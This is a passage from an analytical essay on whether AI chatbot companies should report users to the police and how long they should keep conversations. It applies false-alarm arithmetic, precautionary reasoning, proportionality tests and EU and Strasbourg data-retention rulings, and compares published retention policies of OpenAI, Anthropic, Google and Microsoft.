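| Cut-off | Planners caught | Harmless users flagged | Share of flags that are real | Net value of reporting every flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 5 | 1,000 | 0.50% | +4,000 |
| Strict | 7 | 2,500 | 0.28% | +4,500 |
| Original | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | −1,000 |
| Loose | 10 | 100,000 | 0.01% | −90,000 |

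The strict cut-off is the best of these, although it misses three planners. The company should keep lowering the cut-off as long as each additional planner caught brings fewer than 1,000 additional false flags. Moving from very strict to strict adds 750 false flags per additional planner, but moving from strict to the original setting adds 3,750. If human reviewers check the flags, sending them one more planner justifies having them read about 8,000 more false flags, so the company should choose the original cut-off and catch nine. The right setting therefore depends on what happens after the flag, and a company that drops its reviewers to save money must also make its software stricter.

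*Removable Defects* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI systems that can refer a decision upwards, calling the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" that must change with the stakes. In practice, it can be hard to find out who set a threshold. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026) contrasts medicine, where designers openly weigh the two kinds of error, with policing, where vendors or agencies often set alert thresholds quietly.

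Summary scores can also hide the trade-off. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that ranked a random attack above a random harmless case about 88 percent of the time. When attacks made up 2 percent of cases and the cut-off was set to catch 80 percent of them, the detector raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a simulated test of detecting disloyal employees, two language models had the same F1 score, which combines the share of real cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. But one model flagged three people and the other flagged forty-one.

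### When the danger is common

Signs of suicidal intent are far more common than plans for mass violence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) put the number at 1.2 million people a week, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI warned that its October 2025 estimate might change materially as its methods and users changed.

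The base rate is 15,000 times that of the imagined attackers. The same detector, with 90 percent sensitivity and a 0.01 percent false-alarm rate, would flag about 1.08 million people with such signs and 80,000 without, so about 93 percent of its flags would be correct. No real detector of suicidal language is likely to be that specific. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

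A correct flag here means only that the conversation contains signs of suicidal intent, which are much more common than an attempt that week. A company that sent the police to everyone it correctly flagged would send them to more than a million people a week, most of whom needed something else. Showing a helpline number is at most a small inconvenience to the user, so a low probability is enough to justify it, and the 0.15 percent figure is a good reason to do it routinely, though a poor reason to call an ambulance.

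### Imminence and the value of waiting

The break-even formula assumes that a decision-maker must act now or never. Djulbegovic and colleagues state that the medical version applies when no further diagnostic information is available. But a doctor can often order another test first, so Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two thresholds. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold and test between the two. Above the upper threshold, the doctor should treat at once, because the chance that a test would change the decision is too small to justify the test's risk.

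In the chatbot example, the lower threshold, for reading a conversation, is 0.012 percent, and the upper threshold is about 0.8 percent. Above the upper threshold, the company would do better to report without a review, because a reviewer wrongly dismisses one planner in nine and a false report does only 1 unit of harm. If a false report does 100 units of harm, the upper threshold rises to about 47 percent. The case for insisting on human review, as Cheon and colleagues do, therefore depends heavily on how much a false report harms the person reported.

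Waiting is another kind of test. Suppose a case has a 0.2 percent chance of being real, twice the threshold for reporting. Reporting now has an expected gain of 2 units and an expected loss of almost 1, for a net value of about 1. Waiting a day avoids any false alarm if the user's next messages settle the question, but a real attack might come first. Waiting is worth 1.9 units if a real attacker has a 5 percent chance of striking within the day, but only 0.4 if that chance is 80 percent. The two options are about equal at 50 percent.

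Imminence matters because it reduces the value of finding out more, even though it makes the harm no worse. But an imminent threat does not always justify a report. At a probability of 0.05 percent, which is below the threshold, the expected harm of reporting outweighs the expected benefit however soon the attack might be.

Waiting has little value if no more evidence will arrive. The user may stop writing, and a company that suspends the account loses most of what it could have learned from later messages. If more messages do come, someone has to keep reading them, and watching one user for a week can be more intrusive than the first review. Phoning a contact the user has chosen, or having the chatbot ask the user directly, may settle the matter sooner.

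### Costs without a common scale

The calculation only works if B and C are in the same units, and nobody has a unit for both a death and a stranger reading a confession. Ellis raised this objection to threshold deontology, and it also applies to the formula the legal theorist Robert Alexy uses to weigh rights against each other. Even in medicine, where both sides of the calculation concern one patient's health, Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors' actual thresholds often differ so much from the calculated ones that the calculated ones seem implausible. Part of their remedy is to let the patient weight the harms of treatment. In their formula, a patient who minds those harms twice as much needs twice the probability of disease before accepting treatment.

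A chatbot user cannot choose the weight C in that way, because a report mainly benefits someone else. The user would set C high, the possible victim would set it low, and the company is not neutral either.

Some costs of reporting users to the police can't be assigned to any single case. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, points to the police time spent sorting real threats from false ones. It also warns that people who expect a police report may change what they tell a chatbot or stop confiding in it. This second cost would exist even if every report were correct, because it comes from the policy itself. A company that counts only the harm to wrongly reported users will set the threshold too low.

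The formula is more useful in reverse, to work out from a company's threshold how it weighs the two errors. A company that reports users at a 10 percent probability of violence is acting as if failing to prevent an attack were nine times as bad as making a false report. One that waits for 90 percent is acting as if the false report were nine times as bad. Hardly anyone would defend the second ratio for a mass shooting, so the calculation can rule out extreme thresholds even though it doesn't give a precise one.

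### Base rates that nobody knows

The example assumes ten planners among the 100 million users, but no company could count the real ones. If there were only one, 0.009 percent of the detector's raw flags would point to a real planner, which is well below the line. If there were a hundred, the same detector's share would be 0.9 percent, well above the line.

Human review makes the final decision less sensitive to this uncertainty. With one planner instead of ten, about 0.8 percent of the reviewed cases would still be real, which is eight times the threshold for a report. But the scheme would lose 300 units overall, because staff would have read 10,000 harmless people's conversations to find, on average, less than one planner. The evidence in a case can therefore justify a report even if the programme that found the case was not worth running.

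Base rates are hard to measure for the same reason that detection is hard. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of users, its errors alone would account for two thirds of a measured rate of 0.15 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably. To expect to find one attacker, a company would have to read the conversations of about 10 million randomly chosen users. Counting reports does not solve the problem, because not every report proves real. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) relays the company's figure of more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, without the share that proved real. An honest company would work with a range of base rates and prefer measures that are worth taking across most of that range.

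### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The formula sets no lower limit on the threshold. If preventing an ordinary attack is worth 1,000 units, preventing an engineered pandemic that would kill a million times as many people might be worth a billion. The threshold for a report that does 1 unit of harm would then be one in a billion. Nobody could show that a biology student asking about viruses, or any other user, falls below that, so the formula taken literally would let a company report all its users.

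One possible solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any chance below one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within the day. But each user in the example has only a one in 10 million chance of being a planner, so a company that applied this cut-off to each user separately would dismiss the risk from every user, even though ten of them are planners. Any such cut-off would have to apply to the combined danger from all users.

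Nobody can tell a probability of one in a billion from one in a trillion from a chat message. The calculated threshold can shift by a factor of a thousand depending on the harm, but the probability compared with it is a guess. This is a reason to require some minimum evidence about the particular person, however terrible the threatened harm. The pupil in O'Toole's guide who threatens to use plutonium does not meet that requirement. A user who has ordered laboratory equipment and asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily may meet it, even if the probability of an attack is far below the one needed for a threat to a single person.

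Advocates of precaution would act sooner. They argue that uncertainty about the probability of a catastrophic and irreversible harm does not justify inaction. A company that wrongly reads a user's messages can apologise and delete its copies, but it cannot reverse the deaths caused by an attack it failed to prevent. On this view, average outcomes are also a poor guide when one bad outcome would leave nobody alive to benefit from the good ones.

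The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised strong versions of this principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). His main objection is that they forbid every option, because precautions create risks too. The principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. People overestimate how likely an event is when similar events come easily to mind, and they tend to neglect how unlikely an outcome is when it is frightening enough. A company that has just been in the news over a massacre would struggle to avoid either error.

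The objection applies to chatbots. If a policy of reporting suicidal users deters even a small fraction of 1.2 million people a week from saying how they feel, some who would otherwise have found help may die. Precaution about suicide is therefore a reason both for and against reporting. Large stores of private conversations also carry a catastrophic risk, because a future government could seize them and use them to persecute its opponents.

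Sunstein did defend a narrower precautionary principle for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Under it, people try to avoid the worst outcome while considering what they would give up to do so. For engineered pandemics, this supports making the chatbot refuse detailed help with dangerous pathogens, whoever asks. Refusing frustrates some legitimate researchers, but it doesn't require identifying anyone or sending conversations to a reviewer. Reading every biology student's messages is much harder to justify on the same grounds.

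## The legal test of necessity and proportionality

Judges who review a law on keeping or reading private messages have to compare a loss of privacy with a danger, usually without knowing how likely the danger is. Courts in Europe, Canada and many other countries use the proportionality test, a fixed series of steps, and a measure that fails any step is unlawful. The measure needs a basis in law and a legitimate aim. It has to be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim, and necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well. Finally, it has to be proportionate in the narrow sense, meaning that its benefit at least equals the harm to the right.

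### The steps in order

The test has several sources. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. Its second paragraph lets a public authority interfere only "in accordance with the law" and only when this is "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed aim, such as national security, the prevention of crime or the protection of other people's rights. Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets similar conditions and adds that any limit must respect the essence of the right, a core that no aim can justify destroying. Canada's Charter allows only reasonable limits that the state can justify in a free and democratic society, a phrase the country's Supreme Court turned into a sequence of steps in *R v Oakes* (1986).

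Suppose a parliament orders chatbot companies to keep every conversation for a year, in case the police need it to investigate a planned killing. A secret arrangement between a minister and the companies would be unlawful, because people must be able to foresee when the state may intrude. The law also has to be precise. In *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024), a case about telephone records, the European Court of Human Rights repeated that a surveillance law must specify, among other things, the offences concerned, the categories of people affected, the maximum duration and the rules for using, sharing and erasing the data (Mildebrath and González Vidal, *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks*, 2025).

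A Belgian law of 2022 let telephone and internet companies decide in some circumstances which data they needed to keep, and let them extend the storage period. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court before it rules, considered the law too unclear and imprecise.

Almost every surveillance law has an acceptable aim, but the range of acceptable aims can be limited. In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. *Recalibrating Data Retention in the EU*, an analysis of the EU court's rulings, explains that the directive lists the only aims for which states may depart from that confidentiality. A state could not, for example, rely on the directive to store phone records for the benefit of insurers.

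In *Oakes*, a Canadian drug law failed the suitability test. The law required courts to presume that anyone who possessed a drug intended to traffic in it unless they proved otherwise. Police had found David Oakes with a small amount of hashish oil. The court accepted that fighting the drug trade was a pressing aim, but saw no rational connection between having a small quantity and intending to sell it.

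European judges have asked for much less at this step. In *Škoberne*, the Strasbourg court had "no doubt" that tracing telecommunications could be of considerable importance to the police, although it acknowledged that no empirical data had demonstrated this. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) shows that the evidence is thin. In a 2020 study for the European Commission, law enforcement bodies could not supply reliable figures on how often stored data had been decisive. A 2026 academic study of 11 EU countries from 2000 to 2019 found that crime fell, but only a year or more after they introduced data retention. The fall appeared to come from people being deterred by the sense of being watched, rather than from arrests. This is a problem for the imagined chatbot law, because the same sense of being watched may keep a suicidal user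 from asking for help.

Necessity requires a comparison with the alternatives. The main alternative to storing everyone's data is a quick freeze, an order to preserve particular data once a suspicion arises. Campaigners prefer it because it does not affect most people's data. Governments object that companies can freeze only what they still have, and that companies differ in what they keep for business reasons. A quick freeze is clearly less intrusive but may not work as well. The storage period must also be necessary. Figures from the EU's 2011 evaluation suggested that about 90 percent of the data the police requested was at most six months old, and about 70 percent at most three months. These figures count against storing data for a year, unless the older tenth contains an unusually large share of grave cases. Some police forces say it does for fraud and child abuse, which often come to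 light late.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg considers a measure "necessary" if it meets a pressing social need, which means it must be more than useful but need not be indispensable. The court often merges this test with the final weighing of the measure's benefits against its harms. The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg asks whether an intrusion into private data is strictly necessary.

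A law can pass all these steps and still do more harm than its aim justifies. If storing every conversation were the only way to catch one more thief a year, it would be suitable and necessary for that purpose. To deal with such cases, the court in *Oakes* required measures with more severe effects to have more important aims, which is the same sliding scale that threshold deontologists use.

### American law and private companies

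American constitutional law has no general proportionality test. The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, normally requires the police to get a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. This threshold concerns the strength of the evidence, not the severity of the harm. The police can get a warrant for a minor theft, and in *Mincey v. Arizona* (1978) the Supreme Court refused to drop the requirement merely because the crime was murder. Severity matters more in an emergency, when officers may act without a warrant to save a life. For some other rights, including free speech, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and use narrowly tailored means. This resembles the necessity step.

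For decades, the Fourth Amendment gave almost no protection to records that a person had shared with a company. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a phone's location records.

All these tests apply primarily to states. The Fourth Amendment does not apply to a company that searches its own servers, unless the company is acting for the government. The EU Charter is addressed to EU institutions and to member states when they implement EU law. Companies are subject to the same ideas mostly through statutes. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, a company that processes personal data for its own or someone else's legitimate interests must show that the processing is necessary and that the user's interests do not override the ones it is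 pursuing. Other statutes govern particular situations, such as emergency disclosure to the police. EU law also requires strict necessity for the use of sensitive data in bias audits.

The Strasbourg court can also hold a state responsible for failing to protect people from a company. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an employee's messages to his brother and his fiancée on a work account. The court ruled against Romania because the Romanian courts had not properly examined whether the employer had warned the employee about the monitoring, what reasons justified it and whether a less intrusive method was available. A state that let chatbot companies read any conversation for any reason could face a similar complaint.

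### Alexy's weight formula

The final weighing is the least defined part of the test. Robert Alexy tried to make its structure explicit in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003). His formula uses three quantities for each side:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The numerator concerns the right, and the denominator concerns the aim. I₁ is how severely the measure interferes with the right, and I₂ is how severely the aim would suffer without the measure. A is abstract weight, the importance of a right or aim apart from the facts of the case. Life, for example, has more abstract weight than property. R is how reliable the assumptions on each side are. If W is above 1, the right prevails. If it is below 1, the measure is justified, and if it is exactly 1, there is a stalemate.

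Alexy grades severity as light, moderate or serious, with values of 1, 2 and 4. The values double because he believes that a right becomes increasingly hard to override as the intrusion deepens. He rates the reliability of an assumption as 1 if it is certain, 1/2 if it is plausible and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false.

For the chatbot law, this example assumes that the abstract weights are equal and the loss of privacy is certain. Keeping every conversation is a serious interference, which scores 4. Preventing killings also scores 4, but the assumption that storing everyone's conversations would prevent any killings rates only as "not evidently false", which reduces the benefit to 4 × 1/4 = 1. W is therefore 4/1 = 4, so the law fails.

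If the law instead covers only conversations that software has flagged as possible threats, it does not affect most users, so the interference is moderate and worth 2. These conversations would plausibly help the police, so the benefit is 4 × 1/2 = 2. W is therefore 1, which is a stalemate.

Even if better evidence made everyone certain that the first law would prevent killings, the two sides would be tied at 4. The law's benefit would outweigh the interference with privacy only if its aim had a greater abstract weight than privacy. Narrowing the law helps more than strengthening the evidence, because it reduces the interference and can also make the benefit easier to show.

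In a stalemate, Alexy would leave the decision to the legislature. He discusses a German case in which a court ordered the satirical magazine *Titanic* to pay damages to a paraplegic reserve officer it had called a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". The Federal Constitutional Court treated the damages as a serious interference with free expression. It set aside the damages for "born murderer", the less grave insult, but upheld those for "cripple". In Alexy's analysis, the "cripple" insult produced a stalemate because it was as serious as the interference, so the magazine's right did not outweigh the officer's. A chatbot company has a weaker claim than a parliament to decide stalemates, because nobody elected it to choose between its users' privacy and other people's safety.

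### Do a right and a harm share a scale?

Alexy answers the objection, already raised against the break-even formula, that a loss of privacy and a risk to life have no common unit. He says his formula compares how much each matters from the point of view of the constitution, rather than comparing privacy and life directly. The constitution provides a common standpoint because it protects both. He also argues that people can grade intrusions rationally. For example, making tobacco companies print health warnings is a light interference with their freedom to trade, while banning tobacco would be a serious one, and hardly anyone would reverse that order.

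The reply succeeds for cases as far apart as the warning and the ban, but it is less convincing for close ones, where the result can depend on the numbers assigned to the grades. If light, moderate and serious were worth 1, 2 and 3, with the same discounts for uncertainty, keeping flagged conversations would have an interference of 2 and a benefit of only 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, so the law would fail instead of reaching a stalemate. Alexy's reason for doubling supports a scale that gets steeper, but doesn't show that each step should be worth exactly twice the last. Keeping every conversation would fail on both scales, so that verdict is much more trustworthy than the stalemate.

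The advantage of the coarse grades over the break-even formula is that they limit how much an imagined catastrophe can justify. In Alexy's basic version, no harm counts for more than 4, so a speculative pandemic cannot outweigh every right. But a single murder and a pandemic both count as serious, and a one in four chance and a one in a billion chance may receive the same discount. Alexy allows finer scales, but judges may be unable to draw the distinctions they require.

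### How the EU court matches data to danger

For more than a decade, the Luxembourg court has been deciding how grave a danger must be before a state may obtain different kinds of data, though it does not use Alexy's numbers. The cases concern records about communications, not their content. Identity data shows who holds an account or phone number. An IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection. Traffic data shows who contacted whom, when and for how long, and location data shows where a device was.

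In 2006, the EU's Data Retention Directive required phone and internet companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for between six months and two years, for use against serious crime. The EU Court of Justice annulled it in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). The court accepted the aim and agreed that the data could help, but found that the directive went beyond what was strictly necessary. It covered people with no link to any crime and communications protected by professional secrecy. It also did not define serious crime, required no approval before the police gained access, and set the same range of storage periods however useful the data was.

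The judges also found that the directive left the essence of privacy intact, partly because it did not cover the content of communications. In *Schrems* (2015), the court held that giving authorities generalised access to such content compromises the essence of the right. Chatbot conversations are content, so a law giving the police open access to everyone's conversations might fail before the court considered whether it was proportionate.

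The day after *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Swedish phone company Tele2 told the authorities that it would stop keeping data. The dispute led to *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), in which the court ruled out general retention of traffic and location data to fight even serious crime. States could require targeted retention, for instance in an area where objective evidence pointed to a high risk of serious offences. The police could normally see only the data of people they suspected of involvement in a serious crime, after a court or an independent body had approved the request. When terrorism threatened vital national interests, they could also see other people's data if there was objective evidence that it would help in that specific case.

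Slight intrusions need less justification. *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018) arose when Spanish police wanted to know who had activated SIM cards in a stolen phone. The court allowed police to obtain names and addresses when investigating ordinary crime, because such information reveals little about a person's life.

French and Belgian challenges then led to *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). Mildebrath and González Vidal describe the result as a hierarchy of objectives. A state may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data only when it faces a genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable, and only for a limited time and under independent review. To fight serious crime, it may order targeted retention of that data and, for a limited period, general retention of IP addresses. To fight ordinary crime, it may order companies to keep identity data.

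The 2020 judgment also allowed software to search everyone's traffic and location data for suspicious patterns, but only to counter threats to national security. The search criteria had to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person had to check each positive result. The check addresses the problem that most alarms about a rare danger are false, but the court did not say how accurate the software or the reviewer must be.

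Murder does not count as a threat to national security. In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022), an Irishman convicted of murder challenged phone data that the prosecution had used against him. The court held that even particularly serious crime could not justify storing everyone's phone data, although a threat to the state can. The distinction makes sense as a limit on how often states can use this power, though it is hard to accept from a victim's point of view. Every country has murders every year, so an exception for murder would permit permanent storage of everyone's data, whereas a genuine threat to the state should be unusual.

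Asking for only a small amount of data does not lower the threshold. *Prokuratuur* (2021) concerned an Estonian woman convicted of several thefts, of using another person's bank card and of violence against people involved in court proceedings. The court held that if traffic or location data can reveal precise details of someone's private life, the police may obtain it only to fight serious crime or prevent a serious threat to public security, however little data they request and however short the period it covers. It also held that a public prosecutor who directs the investigation is not independent enough to approve the request. By that standard, a chatbot company's own reviewer would not be an independent check either.

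A second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, in 2024, lowered the threshold for retaining IP addresses. A French agency was using them to identify people who shared copyrighted films and music. The court accepted that a state could require providers to keep everyone's IP addresses, even to investigate ordinary offences, if a "genuinely watertight separation" prevented anyone from combining them with other data to draw precise conclusions about a person's life. The agency sends two warnings before it considers legal action, and learns more about the person each time. Once the combined information could reveal private details, an independent body must approve further access.

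Together, the judgments give each level of harm its own set of data:

| Danger | Data that a state may have companies keep | Data that authorities may obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crime | Everyone's identity data; everyone's IP addresses, if strictly separated from other data | Names and addresses, including the identity behind an IP address if this reveals little else |
| Serious crime or a serious threat to public security | Traffic and location data for targeted people or places; everyone's IP addresses for a limited time | Traffic and location data, normally after independent approval |
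| A genuine threat to national security | Everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time | The same data, including by automated analysis of all of it |

Authorities may use stored data only for the aim that justified storing it or for a more important one. Without this rule, a state could collect everything in the name of national security and then use it to investigate theft. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, French law appears to allow something close to that, because investigators of serious crime can issue a quick-freeze order for data that companies kept on national security grounds.

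### What counts as a serious crime

States have a strong motive to define "serious" crime broadly because so much depends on the term. The EU court leaves the definition largely to them. Some set a minimum for the possible prison sentence, while others list particular offences. Estonia combines a list with a case-by-case judgement of proportionality. Ireland requires a threat to state security for traffic and location data, a serious crime for IP addresses and only an ordinary crime for identity data. Poland has no serious crime threshold.

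In April 2024, the court tested one definition of a serious offence in a case from the Italian city of Bolzano. A prosecutor wanted phone records to find out who had stolen two mobile phones. Italian law allowed this for any offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, which included aggravated theft. The court did not consider three years too low in itself. But a maximum sentence is set for the worst form of an offence, and a particular case may be trivial. A judge must therefore be able to refuse access when the offence is manifestly not serious given conditions in that country.

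This combines a fixed rule with a case-by-case check that can only work in the suspect's favour. A similar arrangement would suit a chatbot company that listed the kinds of threat it might report. A reviewer could not add new kinds of threat to the list, but could decide not to report a user whose message matched it if the user plainly meant no harm.

Some governments want online stalking and hate speech to count as serious despite their moderate penalties. They argue that the police cannot solve these offences without the data, so offenders would go unpunished. The lack of other ways to investigate is relevant to necessity, but it does not make an offence more serious. If it were enough, any trivial offence that leaves only digital traces would justify the most intrusive search.

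States can also stretch the concept of national security. France has kept everyone's data on the basis of a terrorist threat that its public prosecutor has affirmed continuously since 1994, and its highest courts have accepted this. Even if the threat is real, one that lasts three decades makes an exceptional power permanent. In its *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accuses most member states of keeping data retention laws that the court's rulings made illegal. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that EDRi also regards Belgian and Danish laws on targeted retention as general retention in disguise.

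### Bulk interception and encrypted messages in Strasbourg

The Strasbourg court has relied more on controlling the people who search than on ranking dangers. In *Big Brother Watch*, it held that bulk interception of communications does not in itself violate the Convention, and left states considerable freedom to decide whether they need it. It still found that the British system violated Article 8 because it lacked independent authorisation, lacked prior approval of search terms linked to identifiable people, and allowed warrant applications that did not describe the kinds of search term analysts would use. Britain could fix these defects without giving up bulk interception.

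*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) ended differently. Russian law required messaging services to keep records of all communications for a year and their content for six months, and to give the security services the means to decrypt them. In 2017, the authorities ordered Telegram to help them read the messages of six users they suspected of terrorism-related activities. The messages were end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender and the recipient could read them. Telegram refused, saying it could comply only by creating a weakness that would affect every user.

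The court unanimously found a violation, even though the aim of preventing terrorism was as serious as any in *Big Brother Watch*. The storage of everyone's messages was exceptionally wide, Russian law had no adequate safeguards against abuse when the security services gained access, and the duty to decrypt was disproportionate because it would weaken security for everyone. Better procedures could have fixed some of these problems, but they could not have limited a weakness in the encryption to six suspects, because criminals and other governments might exploit it too.

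*Podchasov* is more relevant to chatbots than the data retention cases are, because the data at issue included the content of people's conversations. It suggests that a state which made AI companies store every conversation and give its security services access would lose at the European Court of Human Rights if it relied only on the gravity of terrorism. The case is less relevant to a company that keeps conversations for its own safety reviews, since the company is not a state and its software has to process a message anyway to answer it.

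### The EU's plans in late 2026

The EU has had no common data retention law since 2014. In 2025, most member states supported a new one, and some wanted it to go beyond the court's existing rulings. According to a paper by the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, the Commission planned an impact assessment for the first quarter of 2026 and, if the findings supported it, a proposal by the middle of the year. But in July 2026, González Vidal and Mildebrath (2026) reported in *Towards new EU data retention rules* that the Commission had not yet published the assessment. They described a proposal as less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations.

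The governments disagree about the court's rulings as much as about the data. Slovakia says the rulings favour privacy at the expense of crime victims, and Estonia calls targeted retention technically impractical. Estonia's complaint has some force, because police can rarely know in advance where a crime will happen or who will commit it. Most of the 15 governments that answered a 2025 survey preferred to vary the storage period by type of data and control access more strictly. The Meijers Committee, a Dutch group of legal experts, objects that access rules cannot make up for storing too much data, since the court treats storage as a separate interference.

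A new EU regulation has changed the comparison with milder measures. Since August 2026, authorities in one member state have been able to directly order a provider in another to preserve or hand over electronic evidence. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, EDRi considers this power sufficient, together with the data that companies already keep for business reasons. Supporters of a retention law reply that the power is useless if the data no longer exists.

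The next change may come from the court. In September 2026, Szpunar proposed extending the reasoning of the second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment from IP addresses to all traffic and location data. States could then require everyone's data to be kept for purposes less serious than national security, provided that a watertight separation lasted throughout storage and the storage was limited to what was strictly necessary. He would still strike down much of the Belgian law, which doesn't require such a separation. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, had warned in 2024 that the reasoning about IP addresses could not justify wider retention of more revealing data. Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges, who began deliberating after he delivered it.

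If the judges follow him, how serious a danger must be to justify storage will depend partly on how the data is stored, since separate databases reveal less than combined ones. Separating databases would do little to protect chatbot logs, because a single conversation can contain a user's name, illness, employer and plans for the evening, and anyone who reads it can connect them.

Without waiting for the EU, Germany's government has proposed that internet providers store IP addresses for three months, along with a quick-freeze power for certain traffic and location data. Piratenpartei Deutschland's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), a press release of 16 November by the country's Pirate Party, urged the Bundestag to reject the storage duty, which it was still considering. A short storage period would not make a law lawful if it covered traffic and location data generally. In *SpaceNet*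 (2022), the EU court rejected an earlier German law that required storage for only four or ten weeks. The new proposal depends on the more lenient treatment of IP addresses and on how well it keeps them separate from other data. The EU's separate rules on scanning private messages for child abuse material are also provisional, and Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports their latest extension.

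## When AI companies scan, keep and read conversations

Within the limits of data protection law, chatbot companies largely decide how long to keep a conversation and when an employee may read it. Nearly all of them scan conversations. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) that assess text, images and audio in real time, supported by human reviewers. A contract can keep a customer's conversations out of the logs and away from reviewers without exempting them from scanning. Microsoft, for example, may scan business customers' conversations even when it has agreed not to store them for abuse monitoring.

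### Rules for consumers

The four largest American providers publish different periods for their consumer chatbots.

| Chatbot | Ordinary conversations | After a flag or a human review |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Up to 2 years for the text and 7 years for the classifier's scores |
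| Gemini (Google) | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns saved activity off | Up to 3 years once a person has reviewed them |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 18 months by default | Staff may read suspected violations, with no opt-out |

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated in March, deleting a Gemini chat does not remove a copy that a human reviewer has seen. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors, which makes the remaining copy less dangerous, but its contents can still identify the user. Turning off saved activity stops reviewers from using future chats to improve the product, unless the user sends feedback. Reviewers can still read chats to protect Google, its users or the public.

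The retention periods for Claude come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The longer period applies when software flags a chat as a breach of the company's usage policy, regardless of how severe the harm would be. That policy covers fraud as well as weapons, so a chat about a suspected scam can be kept as long as one about a suspected bomb plot. The classifier's score can also be kept five years longer than the text. During those years, a novelist whom the classifier misread would have trouble clearing their name, because an employee could see that the software had judged the conversation to be a violation but could no longer read it to check.

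Companies use stored conversations for purposes other than safety. Microsoft has people read some Copilot conversations to improve the product, and lets outside research organisations review logs to learn how users look for extremist content. It also uses conversation history to personalise advertising for adults whose settings allow it. Microsoft advises users not to share sensitive data, such as their health status, that they don't want it to use for its stated purposes, and Google gives similar advice about confidential information. People who turn to a chatbot because they are suicidal are unlikely to have read this advice.

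### Rules for businesses

AI companies usually keep data for less time when it comes from businesses that build their own products on these models. These businesses connect through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the classifiers' results. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or any third party from harm.

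Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, stores less. When its software detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and responses for review. Other AI models normally do the first review without storing anything. Microsoft's employees can open only material that the system has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern, and they need a manager's approval. Singh (2025) wrote in an answer on Microsoft's support forum that the storage period is up to 30 days (*Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*).

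Google stores suspicious prompts sent to its ordinary cloud models for up to 90 days. Customers that negotiated a master agreement are exempt by default, but those that accepted the standard online terms are not. Large organisations are more likely to negotiate such agreements, so exposure to a human reviewer depends partly on bargaining power, even though accepting the standard terms does not make a customer more dangerous.

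Azure customers can apply for modified monitoring, which ends both storage and human review. Automated checks may continue, and if they find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. This fits the idea of necessity well, because Microsoft starts with the milder measure and asks for the more intrusive one when there is evidence against a particular customer.

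### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Zero data retention goes further than a short storage period because the provider promises not to keep the content once it has answered. OpenAI offers this to approved API customers, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes that it does not cover ordinary ChatGPT plans, including paid ones. The users most likely to confess something to a chatbot therefore cannot get the strongest protection.

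Even for approved customers, the promise has technical limits. Some API features are designed to store data, such as conversations and uploaded files, until someone deletes it. Others keep data briefly; for example, spoken output can stay on the server for an hour so that a conversation can continue.

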